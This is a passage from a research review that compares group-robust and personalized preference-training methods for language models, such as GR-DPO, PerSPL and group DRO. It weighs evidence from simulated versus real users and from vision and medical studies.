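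These findings are encouraging, but a model can double every margin without changing which answer it ranks higher in any pair. The groups are also tiny. Imai and colleagues evaluated 425 randomly chosen test examples from each data set. If the PRISM examples have the same mix as the full data, about four come from people whose education ended with primary school and about six from people who left during secondary school. The method could also, in principle, harm a minority whose values differ from the majority's, because choices that consistently go against the majority are hard to distinguish from random ones without information about who made them.

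Running GR-DPO on PRISM would be technically easy, but whether the result meant anything would depend on the choice of groups. With religion as the label, the model would be learning the tastes of three Sikh participants, because each of their exchanges would count 270 times as much as one from a non-religious participant, even before the method added weight for a high loss. The method's convergence guarantee would also weaken, since its error bound grows with the square root of N/N(g) for the smallest group. That ratio is about 8 in the country experiment and about 520 for religion in PRISM, so reaching the same error bound would take about 64 times as many rounds.

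Countries in Community Alignment would be a more practical choice. If its 3,603 participants were spread evenly over the five countries, holding out a fifth of them for testing would give about 140 people and 9,000 comparisons per country. That should be enough to detect a difference of two or three points between methods, even after accounting for the similarity among each person's choices. Grouping by country would miss minorities within countries, but it would test worst-group training on preferences that people actually expressed.

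### The same methods on simulated and real users

Without such tests, the next best evidence comes from studies that run other methods on both simulated and real users. If the methods rank the same on both, developers have more reason to trust constructed tests. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of predicting individual users' choices on four data sets, two with simulated users and two with real ones.

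The simulated users come from PersonalLLM, where each user is a weighted mixture of reward models, and from HelpSteer2, where each is a weighted mixture of human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The real users are annotators of Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and 38 active visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots.

PerSPL, Xu and colleagues' own method, uses unlabelled answers. It learns a reward model from each user's few choices, predicts which unlabelled answers that user would like, and retrains on the confident predictions. This requires comparing scores across prompts, so the arbitrary constant that affects MaxMin-RLHF also affects PerSPL. To counter it, PerSPL pushes the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. Without this step, training on the unlabelled answers lowered accuracy for familiar users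 by 2.9 to 6.5 points, and with it the same training raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The arbitrary constant can therefore reduce accuracy substantially, although PerSPL needs scores to be comparable only within each user, not between groups.

The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for users in the training data. It includes the five methods that trained on these data from the same internal representation of answers.

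| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated) | HelpSteer2 (simulated) | TL;DR (real) | Chatbot Arena (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerSPL | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.7 | 83.0 |
| MRM, a starting model that adapts quickly to each user | 91.6 | 70.7 | 70.0 | 80.7 |
| LoRe, a mixture of base rewards for each user | 94.6 | 69.6 | 65.3 | 81.3 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 89.1 | 65.8 | 63.8 | 79.4 |
| Single pooled reward model | 88.8 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 80.3 |

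The five methods rank in the same order on HelpSteer2 and TL;DR. The ranking on PersonalLLM differs from the ranking on each real data set by one swap of adjacent methods. The rankings on the two real data sets differ from each other by two such swaps, so by this measure PersonalLLM predicts each of them better than they predict one another.

Five methods are too few to confirm this apparent good news for simulated users. Five methods can be ordered in 120 ways. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would be identical once in 120 times and exact opposites once in 120 times, so identical rankings have a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 1.7%. Four other orders differ from identical by one swap of neighboring methods, so a ranking with one such swap has a p-value of 2 × 5/120, or 8.3%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Even identical rankings have a p-value of 8.3% with four methods and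 33% with three.

Only the match between HelpSteer2 and TL;DR passes the significance test, and it is fragile. Correcting for the four possible pairings of a simulated data set with a real one raises its p-value from 1.7% to 6.7%. The TL;DR scores in the table also come from training with 100 labels per user. With 150, Group Preference Optimization overtakes LoRe by half a point, so the rankings are no longer identical.

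With all eight methods included, the rank correlation between PersonalLLM and TL;DR is 0.67, short of the 0.74 needed for significance. The HelpSteer2 and TL;DR rankings still agree perfectly, but the additional methods strengthen that evidence less than one might expect, because two of them, variational preference learning and PAL, used much older and smaller language models than the rest. These two ranked last on both data sets, probably for that reason, and any test that distinguishes strong language models from weak ones would have ranked them last too.

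Results from other studies are mixed. In the scores that Dong and colleagues report for eight methods, the rank correlation between PersonalLLM and TL;DR is only 0.37. Kim compared two approaches and the same one did better with both simulated and real annotators, but with only two approaches, that agreement would occur by chance half the time.

Even a significant correlation would show only that the two rankings are related. A developer choosing between the best two methods needs to know whether the simulated users rank those two correctly, and LoRe and MRM swap places between PersonalLLM and TL;DR. The size of the gain also matters. PerSPL beats the pooled model by 6.9 points on PersonalLLM, 8.6 on HelpSteer2 and 7.5 on TL;DR, but by only 2.7 on Chatbot Arena. If PerSPL were expensive to adopt, the smaller gain on Chatbot Arena might not justify the expense, even though PerSPL comes first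 everywhere.

None of the eight methods trains for the worst-off user, and the main results are averages. Ranking the methods by their accuracy for that user would be much noisier. The Chatbot Arena test has 571 comparisons, or about 15 for each user. If a model's true accuracy were 80% for all 38 users, the lowest measured accuracy among them would typically be just under 60%, and which user had it would depend mostly on chance.

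### Group robust training in vision and medicine

GR-DPO is based on group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which has a longer record. Group DRO has done well on image tasks designed around a misleading shortcut, such as telling waterbirds from landbirds. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared correction methods and found that group DRO noticeably improved average accuracy across groups on most of its data sets. Group DRO generally did better than a method that retrains only the last layer of the network on a small subset of the data. The study attributes this to the fact that group DRO can change every layer and uses the whole training set.

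This result favours the way Ramesh and colleagues trained their language model, since they adjusted all its layers. However, their convergence proof doesn't cover training all layers.

Improving accuracy on minority groups sometimes lowered it on majority groups. On one version of a data set called Squares, the original network misclassified nearly all examples from the minority groups. After group DRO, it classified about half of them correctly, but its accuracy on the majority groups fell. On another version, minority accuracy rose substantially while majority accuracy stayed high. The training method was the same in both cases, so the structure of the data determined how much majority accuracy fell.

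Worst-group gains have been harder to achieve on real groups of patients. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations* (2022), Pfohl and colleagues used medical records to predict deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions within 30 days. They compared group DRO and several variations on ordinary training. With relatively few exceptions, no approach did better for each group of patients than ordinary training on all the data.

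*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) found a similar result on medical images. It compared eleven training algorithms, including group DRO, and the methods designed to reduce bias did not significantly improve fairness over ordinary training. However, the rule for choosing which version of a trained model to keep could make a significant difference. This is a reason for caution about the country experiment, where one method's training schedule followed the average loss and the other's followed the worst group's loss.

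Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one test built around shortcuts could do poorly even on another such test. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the test that most resembles the real problem. For preference training, that would mean testing on constructed groups whose size, consistency and overlap in taste are close to those of the real groups.

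The results for birds and patients probably differ because the groups do badly for different reasons. A network that classifies birds by their background has learned the wrong rule, and giving more weight to waterbirds pictured on land makes it learn a better one. A model may predict poorly for a group of patients because their outcomes are harder to predict from the records, or because there are too few of them. Extra weight can't supply the missing information, and it may reduce accuracy for other patients.

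Real demographic groups in preference data seem closer to the patients. Recorded attributes predict little about individual choices, people are inconsistent, and many groups are small. Constructed groups with opposite tastes are more like the birds, because a pooled model learns a rule that is clearly wrong for one of them. If this comparison is right, worst-group weights should produce large gains on many constructed groups and small gains on most real groups.

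The analogy is limited because preferences can conflict in a way that medical outcomes can't, and no amount of data from the majority will show what the minority wants. A group with distinctive preferences could therefore gain much more from being handled separately than a group of patients would. But most of that gain would come from telling the model which group it is answering, which ordinary IPO also did in the country experiment. The analogy applies better to the extra gain from worst-group weights than to MaxMin-RLHF's choice of a shared answer.

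Pfohl and colleagues concluded that improving predictions for a group of patients may require collecting more data about that group or reducing the noise in the prediction task. For preferences, this would mean recruiting more members of underserved groups and getting more informative choices from each.
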